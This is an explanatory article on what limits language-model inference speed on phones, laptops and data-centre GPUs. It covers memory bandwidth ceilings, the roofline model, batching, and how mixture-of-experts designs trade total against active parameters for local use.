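# Hardware-efficient AI models, and whether small local models will matter more than scale

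## Compute, memory capacity and bandwidth: what limits a running model

A hardware-efficient AI model is designed to need less arithmetic, less memory or less movement of data for each piece of text it produces. At present most questions go to frontier models, the most capable models of their date, which run in large data centres. One argument holds that AI chips will become plentiful and that models will then move onto people's own phones and computers. If that happens, will a model's efficiency matter more than its size?

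### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a set of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. For each token, the computer multiplies numbers representing the text by the weights and adds up the products, layer after layer. A dense model uses every weight for each token, in one multiplication and one addition. A dense model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, plus some more to relate the token to the preceding text.

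Ordinary processors do this kind of arithmetic slowly. Accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and the neural units in phones, are chips designed to do it faster.

Running a finished model is called inference, and it has two phases with very different needs. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calls it "two tasks in disguise". During prefill, the machine reads the prompt and can process its tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through the model. To avoid recomputing the earlier text on every pass, the machine stores some results for each earlier token in the KV cache (short for "keys" and "values") and rereads them for each new token.

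Local inference means running a model on the user's own phone, computer or office machine, usually for one person, whereas a data centre runs it for many customers at the same time. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a large study of local models, also limits them by size, to at most 20 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses to produce a single token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B meets that limit because it activates only about 5 billion parameters per token, but it stores 117 billion, too many to fit in most laptops' memory. For somebody choosing a machine, it is more useful to call a model small if its weights, as stored, fit in the memory of one consumer device.

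### Arithmetic, capacity and bandwidth

Three properties of a device determine how well it runs a model: compute, the number of arithmetic operations it can do each second; memory capacity, the number of bytes it can hold; and memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can move from memory to the processor each second. A manufacturer can raise any of them without raising the others.

A model whose weights don't fit in memory can still run from slower storage, but usually too slowly to be of much use. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB, which is more than any current MacBook Pro can hold in memory. At 4 bits, they take up 35 GB in theory and about 40 GB in practice, because the usual 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and keep some weights at higher precision.

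Data centres face the same threshold at a larger scale. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) examines Llama-405B, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Serving it at all takes at least 385 GB of memory, spread over several chips. Serving 32 people with long texts takes at least 881 GB, because each person's text needs its own KV cache. Even with enough capacity, bandwidth limited speed to about 750 tokens per second for each user with the best memory of the time.

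A chip can have less memory than another but far more bandwidth. Cerebras, an American chip company, makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer and puts the memory on the wafer itself. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) compares it with Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. The H100 has 80 GB of memory and reads it at 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second, while the Cerebras chip has 44 GB and reads it at 21,000 TB per second, some 6,000 times faster. The Cerebras chip therefore produces text extremely quickly while the model and its cache fit in 44 GB, but makes little sense at its price once they outgrow it.

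### The speed limit for a single user

The memory inside an ordinary accelerator's processor is tiny compared with a model. The weights therefore cannot stay next to the arithmetic units from one token to the next. For every new token the chip has to fetch all the weights that the token needs from main memory again, along with the KV cache. However fast the arithmetic, producing a token cannot take less time than this reading. Turned round, that gives a ceiling on decode speed for one user:

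tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For a dense model and a short text, the bytes read per token are close to the stored size of the weights. The formula has no term for arithmetic.

At 4 bits, the dense 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 40 GB. A MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip has a bandwidth of 546 GB per second, so its ceiling for this model is 546 ÷ 40, or 13.7 tokens per second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports an actual speed of 8 to 12 tokens per second, which is 59% to 88% of the ceiling. This is fairly close to the ceiling, but only a rough check because the article does not describe its measurement method. Ten tokens per second is faster than most people read, but it is slow for a model that reasons at length before it answers, since 5,000 tokens of reasoning would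 take more than eight minutes.

A dense model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB at 4 bits. On the newer M5 Max, which has a bandwidth of 614 GB per second, the ceiling rises to 41 tokens per second. If the laptop reaches the same share of its ceiling as before, it would generate roughly 24 to 36 tokens per second, and the 5,000 tokens would take two to three and a half minutes. The ceiling is three times as high, and nearly all of the increase comes from shrinking the weights from 40 GB to 15 GB, which multiplies the ceiling by 2.7. The newer laptop multiplies it by another 1.12.

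These figures are for short texts. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that decode on these machines slows by 30% to 50% past about 10,000 tokens, because the growing KV cache adds to the data the chip must read.

Real machines run below the ceiling, sometimes far below it. Thor, an engineer who runs the course site ApX Machine Learning, gives the example of a 14 GB model on an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU from 2020 with a bandwidth of 936 GB per second. The formula allows 67 tokens per second, and the expected result is 60 to 65. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia data-centre GPUs, with one user and texts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. On the L4, a modest card with 300 GB per second, Qwen-2.5-7B reached about 81% of the ceiling with the shortest text. On the H100, which has eleven times the L4's bandwidth,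 it reached only 27% and produced tokens a little under four times as fast as on the L4.

Chen attributes the gap to overhead. A GPU produces each token by running many small programs in a row, and the computer's main processor has to start each one. Starting a program takes about the same time on any card, but the L4 reads memory so slowly that the delay is hidden, unlike on the H100. Chen tested this with CUDA Graphs, which records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command. Decode became 26% faster on the H100 and 3% faster on the L4, as the explanation predicts. But this raises the H100 only from 27% of its ceiling to about 34%. It removes somewhat more than a quarter of the excess time, so most of the gap comes from another cause or from overhead that CUDA Graphs doesn't remove. Chen also used general-purpose research software, and a program tuned for a single user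 might get closer to the ceiling.

The L4 is more relevant than the H100 to local inference, because the M5 Max has twice the L4's bandwidth but less than a fifth of the H100's. The next card up in Chen's tests, the L40S at 864 GB per second, still reached 72% of its ceiling with the same model and text. The simple formula therefore predicts speed reasonably well on the machines people own, but poorly for one person's request on a top data-centre chip.

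Software matters on the slower cards too. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 should make the L4 nearly four times as fast. One common program for 4-bit weights cut the time per token only from 62 to 59 milliseconds, while another, written for that generation of cards, cut it to 17. The H100 took 12 milliseconds with CUDA Graphs and 16-bit weights. The comparison favors the L4 because the H100 did not get the smaller weights, but it shows that a 4-bit model on a cheap card can approach the speed of a 16-bit model on an expensive one.

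Prefill speed depends mainly on arithmetic, as a comparison of Apple's last two top laptop chips suggests. In March, Apple (2026) credited the M5 Max with more than four times the peak GPU arithmetic of its predecessor, the M4 Max, while bandwidth rose by 12%. iClarified's *Apple Introduces MacBook Pro With M5 Pro and M5 Max* (2026) reports Apple's claim that the new chip also processes prompts up to four times faster. These are a manufacturer's best cases, but they fit the theory that prompt reading speeds up with arithmetic, while the maximum speed of writing the answer rises only with bandwidth. An owner who upgrades should wait much less time for a reply to a long document to begin, but the reply should then arrive at nearly the old pace.

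### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Engineers describe the difference between prefill and decode with a single number. The arithmetic intensity of a task is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves from memory. The roofline model then says how much arithmetic a chip can get done. *GQLA* (2026), a paper on adapting models to different chips, states it compactly, and in words it reads:

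attainable operations per second = the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Plotted against intensity, this is a line that climbs and then goes flat, like the edge of a roof. Extra arithmetic units don't help on the slope, where memory bandwidth is the limit, and extra bandwidth doesn't help on the flat part, where arithmetic is the limit. The two parts meet at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak arithmetic rate divided by bandwidth. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) applies the same model to Apple computers and a gaming GPU, drawing the roof from measured peak bandwidth and arithmetic rates.

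Baseten's *2.4 Calculating Inference Bottlenecks*, a chapter from a company that hosts models, works out the ridge point of the H100. The chip can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ridge point of about 295 operations per byte.

Decoding for one user falls far short of the roughly 295 operations per byte that the H100 needs to reach its peak arithmetic rate. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, and generating a token uses it for two operations, so the intensity is about one operation per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a range of one to two. At an intensity of one, the H100 performs about a third of one per cent of the arithmetic it is capable of.

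At 16 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model fills 54 GB, which fits on one H100. Reading it all at 3.35 TB per second takes 16 milliseconds. The 54 billion operations for one token take only 0.055 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle for almost all of each step.

Data centres get round this by batching, which means serving a set of requests together. The chip fetches a block of weights and applies it to the current token of every request in the batch before fetching the next block. The number of bytes read stays the same while the number of operations grows with the batch, so with 16-bit weights the intensity is roughly equal to the number of requests. At 295 requests, the arithmetic for the 27-billion-parameter model takes 16 milliseconds, as long as reading the weights. Up to that point an extra request adds almost nothing to the time for a step, but beyond it each one slows the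 whole batch down. With 295 requests, each customer still gets at most about 62 tokens per second, as a lone user would, but the chip produces about 18,000 tokens per second in total. Batching also spreads the cost and energy of reading the weights over everyone in the batch.

The break-even batch varies with the hardware and the number format. How To Scale Your Model uses the same reasoning to get 240 requests for Google's TPU v5e, an older chip. If the weights are stored in 8 bits and the arithmetic stays at 16, the figure halves to 120, because the chip reads half as many bytes. If the arithmetic also drops to 8 bits, the chip does it twice as fast and the figure returns to 240. On an H100 with 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, the break-even batch would be about 74 requests.

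Sources differ on whether the ratio is stable over time. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a blogger's notes on an analysis by the chip designer Reiner Pope, puts it at around 300 for most GPUs and treats it as roughly constant over three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips, starting with the A100. The survey finds that it rose from the A100 to the H100. Nvidia's published 16-bit figures support the survey, giving a ratio of about 153 for the A100, half the H100's value, so "a few hundred" is a safer summary than any exact number.

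Prefill needs no such arrangement. A prompt of 1,000 tokens is already a batch of 1,000, so the GPU can read the weights once for the whole prompt. Any prompt longer than a page or so keeps an H100's arithmetic units busy. This is why Stratechery describes GPUs as wasting expensive memory bandwidth during prefill and arithmetic capacity during decode, and expects the industry to build separate hardware for different parts of inference.

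Batching has a limit of its own, because requests can share the weights but not their KV caches. Each request has a different text behind it. A bigger batch means more caches to hold and to read, and the intensity of that part of the work stays near one operation per byte however many requests there are. How To Scale Your Model puts everything into one formula for the time that a step takes:

step time = (requests × size of one KV cache) ÷ bandwidth + the larger of (2 × requests × parameters ÷ peak operations per second) and (size of weights ÷ bandwidth)

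The textbook applies the formula to Llama 2 13B, an older model with an unusually large cache, running on eight TPU chips with texts of 8,192 tokens. A single request could get about 200 tokens per second, while a batch of eight would get 659 in total, or about 82 each. Batching raises total output but slows each request, even though this batch is far too small for arithmetic to be the limit.

In the H100 example, the caches would run out of memory even sooner. The weights take up 54 GB, leaving 26 GB. Divided among 295 requests, that is less than 90 MB each, enough for only a short exchange. Operators therefore spread a model over several chips to make room, but even then, according to the textbook, 240 simultaneous requests are hard to reach outside bulk processing. A typical server may therefore not reach the roughly 300 requests at which arithmetic, rather than reading the weights, would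 become the limit.

One person at a laptop has no other users' requests to batch with. Running several AI agents at once creates a small batch, which helps, but four or eight requests are still far fewer than a few hundred. More arithmetic capacity would not make the answers come faster either, as the H20-3e, a chip that complies with American export restrictions, illustrates. By the figures in *GQLA*, it has about a seventh of the arithmetic capacity of the H800, a close relative of the H100, but more memory bandwidth. Its ridge point is about 31, compared with 295 for the H800. Prefill and large batches are much slower on such a chip, but the speed of a single user's decode depends only on bandwidth. The figures imply that the H20-3e has about 1.4 times the H800's bandwidth, so the roofline model predicts that it would write an answer roughly 40% faster. If accelerators do become plentiful,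 then, local users will gain much less from added arithmetic capacity than from fast memory.

### What current devices offer

Apple does not publish a bandwidth figure for its newest phones, but we can estimate one. At the launch of the iPhone 18 Pro in September, Apple (2026) said that the A20 Pro chip has 50% more memory bandwidth than the A19 Pro. MacRumors (2026) gives the A19 Pro's rating as 76.8 GB per second, so the new chip should reach about 115 GB per second. Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine* notes that the increase matches leaks about a memory connection 50% wider than the old one. The memory capacity is less certain, though a Notebookcheck report from before the launch implies 12 GB. Power is also limited, because a phone can get rid of only a few watts of heat for any length of time.

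The laptop figures come from Apple's official specification, *MacBook Pro (14-inch, M5 Pro or M5 Max)*, for the version with the most memory. The chip is still current, as the touchscreen MacBook Pro that Apple unveiled in October has no new processor (Mehrotra, 2026, *The MacBook Pro finally gets a touchscreen with M5 Pro muscle*). The laptop's 96-watt power adapter gives a fair idea of how much power it can draw. At that rate, the 72.4-watt-hour battery would last 45 minutes.

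The gaming GPU in the table is Nvidia's RTX 5090, which came out in 2025. The data-centre GPU is Nvidia's H100, which Stratechery in May 2026 still called the chip most used for inference, though it is no longer the fastest. *Entries for July 14, 2026* lists Nvidia's newer Rubin chip with 288 GB of memory and 20 TB per second of bandwidth. The power figures for both GPUs are Nvidia's ratings and exclude the rest of the computer, while the laptop's figure is for the adapter that powers the whole machine. The last two columns are calculated from memory capacity and bandwidth alone.

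| Device | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Power | Ceiling for a 15 GB dense model, one user | Ceiling for a dense model that fills the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (iPhone 18 Pro) | about 12 GB | about 115 GB/s | a few watts | does not fit | 10 tokens/s |
| Laptop (MacBook Pro, M5 Max) | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 96 W adapter | 41 tokens/s | 5 tokens/s |
| Gaming GPU (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | 119 tokens/s | 56 tokens/s |
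| Data-centre GPU (H100) | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 700 W | 223 tokens/s | 42 tokens/s |

The laptop has four times as much memory as the gaming GPU but reads it at a third of the speed, so a dense model large enough to fill that memory would run at under five tokens per second. Most of the memory is therefore of little use to a dense model, but it becomes useful if a model can store many parameters and read only a few of them for each token.

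## Mixture of experts: total parameters versus active parameters

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model stores many parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs. The active parameter count determines how much arithmetic each token requires and, when the model serves a single user, how many bytes the chip must read per token.

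### Inside an MoE layer

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention relates a token to the text before it, and a feed-forward network then processes every token separately. The feed-forward networks usually hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many such networks side by side, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token.

The router multiplies the token's vector, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the model, by a small learned matrix. This gives one score per expert. The layer then runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, each weighted by its score:

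output = sum, over the chosen experts, of (expert's score × expert's output)

If four experts score 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and the model uses two per token, the layer runs the first two and adds 0.5 times the first output to 0.3 times the second. Many models rescale the two scores so that they add up to one. The router selects experts separately for each token in each MoE layer. The experts and the router are trained together, and training divides the work among the experts in whatever way lowers the model's error. Despite the name, nobody assigns them subjects.

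Many models also have shared experts, which process every token without routing. A shared expert can learn computations that all tokens need, so the routed experts don't each have to learn them. The model card of *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists two shared experts and 896 routed experts, of which each token uses 16.

Without a correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, because an expert that does slightly better early in training gets more tokens, learns more from them and scores higher still. The other experts waste memory, and the chips that hold the overused experts delay the rest. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, used a training penalty that grows as the assignment becomes more uneven. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, instead add a bias to each expert's score when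 the router chooses, and adjust the biases throughout training to even out the load. Letting each expert pick its own tokens would be simpler and would balance the load perfectly, but Guo, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *SonicMoE*, point out that this doesn't work for generating text, because an expert's pick depends on tokens that the model has not yet produced.

### From 137 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion

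Jacobs and colleagues introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues added them to an LSTM, the kind of language network that preceded transformers, and scaled the model to 137 billion parameters. Researchers later added them to the transformer's feed-forward layers. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token.

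The leading open-weight models of late 2026 have the same general design. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first overall on December 3 and Amazon Ergo first among American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same parameter counts as Kimi K3. The table's figures for Kimi K2 come from the Kimi Team's report *Kimi K2* (2025), those for Mistral Large 4 from *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026), those for DeepSeek V4 Pro from the blog post *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, and those for Amazon Ergo from Raschka's gallery of model designs.

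| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

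None of the models in the table counts as small. Kimi K3.1 Pro has four times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3 and nearly three times as many active ones. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 1.4 TB, eleven times the memory of the largest MacBook Pro.

### One request and many

Each MoE layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts, and a token uses 8 of them. Suppose that routing is uniform, so that every expert is equally likely to be among the 8. A token then skips any given expert with a probability of 31/32. If a batch has n requests, each producing one token, the number of different experts that the chip has to read is on average

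256 × (1 − (31/32)ⁿ)

| Requests in the batch | Experts read | Experts read per token | Tokens per expert read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 57 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 163 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 256 | 1 | 8 |
| 9,440 | 256 | 0.03 | 295 |

A lone user gets the full benefit, because the chip reads only one thirty-second of the expert weights for each token. Additional requests mostly use different experts, so with 32 requests the chip reads 163 experts, only 36% fewer per token than with one request. In a dense model, serving 32 requests together would cut the bytes read per token by 97%.

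Each expert needs about 295 tokens to keep an H100 fully busy with 16-bit weights, but it receives only one token in 32. The batch therefore has to grow to about 9,400 requests, compared with 295 for a dense model. Long prompts have the same problem. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives each expert only about 31, so reading weights still limits speed.

Real routing isn't uniform, because tokens from similar texts tend to pick some of the same experts. A batch will usually touch fewer experts than the formula predicts, and some experts will get more than their share of the work. This makes the effect smaller but doesn't change the pattern, which also matters to somebody running several AI agents on one laptop. Eight agents using a dense model could share each reading of the weights, while sharing with this MoE model would save about a tenth of the reading if routing were uniform.

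Data centres handle thousands of requests at once by spreading the experts over many chips, a method called expert parallelism. Each chip holds a few experts and receives the tokens meant for them from all the other chips. This adds traffic between chips, because in every MoE layer each token's vector has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts and the results sent back.

### Designs fitted to the hardware

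The links between GPUs are much faster within a machine than between machines. DeepSeek-V3's router therefore picks each token's eight experts from at most four machines. In training runs on machines with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each, Sarkar and colleagues found that spreading the experts over more GPUs helped as long as they stayed within one machine and hurt once they spanned more than one.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (Nvidia, 2026) describes LatentMoE, a design that compresses each token's vector before the experts work on it. When a chip serves few users, reading expert weights takes most of the time, and each expert's size is proportional to the width of the vector it works on. When many chips serve many users, traffic between them takes most of the time, and that traffic is proportional to the same width multiplied by the number of experts per token. A narrower vector therefore reduces both.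 In Nemotron 3 Super, a learned matrix shrinks the vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, the experts work on the short version, and another matrix expands their combined result. Each expert is then a quarter of the size, so Nvidia uses four times as many experts and activates four times as many per token, which gives 512 experts with 22 active. The router and the shared expert still see the full vector. Quality collapses if the short vector is too small to carry what the task needs.

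Nvidia reports that Nemotron 3 Super has up to 2.2 times the throughput of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and up to 7.5 times that of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, at comparable accuracy. These figures don't isolate the effect of LatentMoE, because Nemotron 3 Super also drafts several tokens at once and replaces most of its attention layers with a kind that needs less computation, and the Qwen model ran with 16-bit numbers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a variant of LatentMoE, which is better evidence that the idea is sound. Kimi K3's model card gives an expert width of 3,584, compared with 7,168 for the rest of the model.

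The number and size of the experts also affect how well a GPU does the arithmetic. Guo and colleagues derive the arithmetic intensity of an expert with 16-bit numbers:

arithmetic intensity = 3 ÷ ((2 + 2G) ÷ d + 3 ÷ (T × ρ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the batch, ρ the share of experts that each token uses, d the width of the token vector, and G that width divided by the inner width of an expert. T × ρ is the average number of tokens per expert. When this number is small, the intensity is roughly equal to it, which is the rule behind the 9,400 requests. With large training batches, the other term starts to matter. Take a model with a width of 4,096, a batch of 32,768 tokens and one expert in 32 active. Experts 1,024 wide reach an intensity of about 560, above the 295 that the H100 needs. Splitting each into four experts 256 wide lowers the intensity to about 270, just below that threshold.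 Many small experts usually make a better model for the same amount of arithmetic, but the chip does that arithmetic more slowly.

A GPU also multiplies matrices in fixed blocks, called tiles, of for example 128 tokens. If an expert receives 130 tokens, the GPU computes two full tiles and discards 126 rows. On average, about half a tile is wasted per expert, which is minor when each expert receives thousands of tokens but a fifth of the work when each receives 256. During training, Guo and colleagues' SonicMoE software rounds each expert's token count to a nearby multiple of the tile size, changing the count by at most one tile. In very sparse models, this made the MoE computation up to 16% faster on H100s. Quality did not suffer in tests on models of 1.4 to 1.8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

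Most of SonicMoE's speed comes from moving data while the chip is computing and from storing fewer intermediate results. With it, 64 H100s trained a 7-billion-parameter MoE on 213 billion tokens a day, while an earlier program needed 96 H100s for 225 billion. Each GPU therefore processed 42% more tokens through software changes alone, with the routing unchanged.

### How sparse should a model be?

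Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to many small training runs to predict a larger model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token. Training takes about 6 × active parameters × training tokens arithmetic operations, so inactive parameters don't count toward the total.

If arithmetic is the only constraint, a model should be as sparse as possible. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that for a given training budget the loss kept falling as the share of inactive experts rose. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so they needed less arithmetic per token and the same budget covered more training tokens. Sarkar and colleagues found the same in about 150 runs, up to their sparsest models, which had 98.5% of their parameters inactive.

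But a company has a certain number of GPUs for a certain number of days, and sparse models use GPUs inefficiently. At the sparse end of one of Sarkar and colleagues' comparisons, a useful operation took 1.7 times as long as at the dense end. Once they accounted for this and for memory, the best model was no longer the sparsest. For 256 B200 GPUs and 20 days, it had 96 experts with two active, and 95.6% of its parameters were inactive. For other cluster sizes and durations, the best inactive share stayed between 91.5% and 96.3%, with no clear trend. Four of the six models in the table of open-weight models fall inside this range, and the other two are just outside it. The agreement may be partly luck, since the result depends on one type of GPU and rather basic training software. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) finds that the loss is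 nearly flat around the best shape, so the exact choice doesn't matter much.

Memory is the limiting factor for local use, which makes sparsity look much less attractive. When Abnar and colleagues held the total number of parameters fixed, an intermediate level of sparsity worked best, and that level fell as the training budget grew. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained more than 280 models, fitted a scaling law to the results, and used it to find the best number of experts for hardware with a given amount of memory. They assumed 16-bit weights, a cache for 16,000 tokens and one active expert per token. A model with only one expert is dense.

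| Training budget (operations) | 24 GB (gaming GPU) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

With a small training budget, a dense model big enough to fill the memory would see too few tokens to perform well, so it is better to have many parameters and use few at a time. With a larger budget, there is enough compute to train every parameter on every token, and leaving most of them idle wastes scarce memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues emphasize that an MoE can beat a dense model of the same total size, which they confirmed with 1.1-billion-parameter models trained with equal compute. This is compatible with dense models being better at large budgets, because the budgets in that test were small.

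Current training budgets are large. Nemotron 3 Super's 12.7 billion active parameters and 25 trillion training tokens come to about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, beyond the last row of the table. That row is itself a long extrapolation, as the largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters. Still, models that people run on laptops seem consistent with it. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists two Qwen3.6 models. The dense one has 27 billion parameters, takes up 15 GB and scores 46 on a general index of ability, while the MoE has 35 billion, takes up 19 GB and scores 43. Google's two Gemma 4 models show a wider gap in the same direction. The Qwen MoE has only 3 billion active parameters, though, so it reads roughly a ninth as many bytes per token. Someone waiting for an answer may reasonably accept a score three points lower in exchange for the extra speed, which the scaling law does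 not take into account.

Running the same layers twice is another way to get more out of each stored parameter when memory is very tight. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the options at a fixed training budget. The predicted optimum was a model with 8 experts and two passes through the layers when the weights had 3 GB of memory, and 16 experts and a single pass when they had 10 GB.

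All these laws predict loss, but two models with equal loss can perform differently on some tasks. In Abnar and colleagues' tests, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss on reading comprehension, but not on knowledge or language tasks. A plausible reason is that some tasks need computation as well as stored knowledge, and a sparse model does less computation per token. Writing out their reasoning before answering, which adds computation, helped the MoE models more than the dense ones.

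### On a laptop and a small board

In theory, an MoE suits a single user as long as the whole model fits in memory. In June 2026, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on two devices in *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* One was a MacBook Pro with an M2 Pro chip and 16 GB of memory. The other was a Jetson Orin Nano, an 8 GB Nvidia board for robots and cameras, set to a 15-watt mode. The MoE was OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, and uses 8 of 64 experts per token. They compared it with three dense models, running all four in the same program and 4-bit format. Each model ran 45 times per device, generating up to 256 tokens per run.

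| Model | Active / total parameters (billions) | File (GB) | Laptop (tokens/s) | Jetson (tokens/s) | Peak memory, Jetson (GiB) | Energy per token, Jetson (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.81 | 127.4 | 33.4 | 1.87 | 0.45 |
| OLMoE | 1.3 / 6.9 | 4.21 | 114.5 | 22.9 | 8.01 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.99 | 88.0 | 24.6 | 2.09 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 / 2.0 | 1.71 | 59.9 | 15.4 | 3.44 | 0.93 |

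Alfarizy and colleagues conclude that on low-bandwidth hardware "inference cost tracks total parameters, not active ones". This is clearly right for memory. OLMoE needed far more memory than any of the dense models, and it fit on the Jetson only because the operating system compressed some of the memory's contents.

The paper's own measurements suggest that speed depends on active parameters rather than total parameters. OLMoE has more than three times as many total parameters as Gemma-2-2B, but it was 91% faster on the laptop and 49% faster on the Jetson. Multiplying each model's speed by its file size gives the rate at which the device would have to read memory if it read the whole file for every token. On the laptop, that rate is 87 to 103 GB per second for the dense models and 482 for OLMoE. Apple rates the laptop's M2 Pro chip at 200, so the laptop can't have been reading all of OLMoE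 for every token. Counting only the active share of the file gives 91 GB per second for OLMoE, which is within the dense models' range.

The MoE does less well on the Jetson, where the dense models work out to 24 to 27 GB of weights per second and OLMoE, counting only active weights, to 18. OLMoE ran about 30% slower than its active parameters would suggest, and slightly slower than Qwen2.5-1.5B, although the paper's text places it ahead. Collecting the chosen experts' weights from scattered places in memory may explain some of the slowdown, and so may the compressed memory. The router's arithmetic isn't the cause, since it took less than 9% of the time spent in MoE layers on that board.

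The energy figures are harder to interpret. OLMoE used 2.1 times as much energy per token as Llama-3.2-1B but about the same as Gemma-2-2B, which is again far from what its total parameter count would predict. The measurement also seems odd, because OLMoE drew 8.5 watts on average and generated 22.9 tokens per second, which should come to 0.37 joules per token, not the reported 0.96. The same check on the dense models gives results much closer to the reported ones. The energy readings for OLMoE probably include considerable time when the board was not generating tokens, perhaps because it was short of memory. On a board with more memory, OLMoE might do considerably better.

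This was one small MoE model, and Alfarizy and colleagues didn't measure answer quality. A larger example is gpt-oss-120b, a 63 GB file with 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters active. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 40 to 60 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with the M4 Max, against 8 to 12 for the dense 70-billion-parameter model. So the MoE runs about five times as fast despite having more parameters.

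That is still well below its ceiling. If the active weights use as many bits each as the file's average, each token requires reading 2.75 GB, and at 546 GB per second the ceiling is about 200 tokens per second. The actual ceiling is lower, perhaps 150, because the attention layers, which every token uses, take more bits per weight than the experts do. The laptop therefore runs this model at between a quarter and two fifths of the possible speed, compared with 59% to 88% for the dense model.

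At 40 to 60 tokens per second, gpt-oss-120b takes 17 to 25 milliseconds per token. Reading the weights should account for 5 to 7 of those, leaving 10 to 20 for everything else. The dense model spends 73 milliseconds on reading and 10 to 52 on everything else. The overhead may well be similar in absolute terms, but it takes up a larger share of the MoE's time because reading the weights is so quick, as with Chen's fast H100. If so, better software could still speed up MoE models on laptops quite a lot, whereas the dense model is already near its limit. The reported speeds are only a rough guide, so this inference is rough too.

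### Experts that don't fit in memory

Since each token uses only a few experts, the rest could in principle be stored on a slower device until the router selects them. Alfarizy and colleagues list several systems that do this, including Mixtral-offloading, Fiddler and MoE-Infinity. Most are designed for computers in which the GPU has its own memory and can fetch experts from the larger main memory. A MacBook or a phone has a single pool of memory for everything, so the slower device would be the drive.

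If a laptop can hold only half of gpt-oss-120b in memory, and half of the active weights are missing each time, it has to fetch about 1.4 GB per token from its drive. A drive that reads 10 GB per second takes 0.14 seconds to do this, which limits the laptop to about 7 tokens per second. That is slow but usable for short answers. With a dense model of the same size, the laptop would have to fetch more than 30 GB per token, which would take over three seconds. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 52 GB of active weights at 4 bits, so with nearly the whole model on the drive, each token would take about five seconds.

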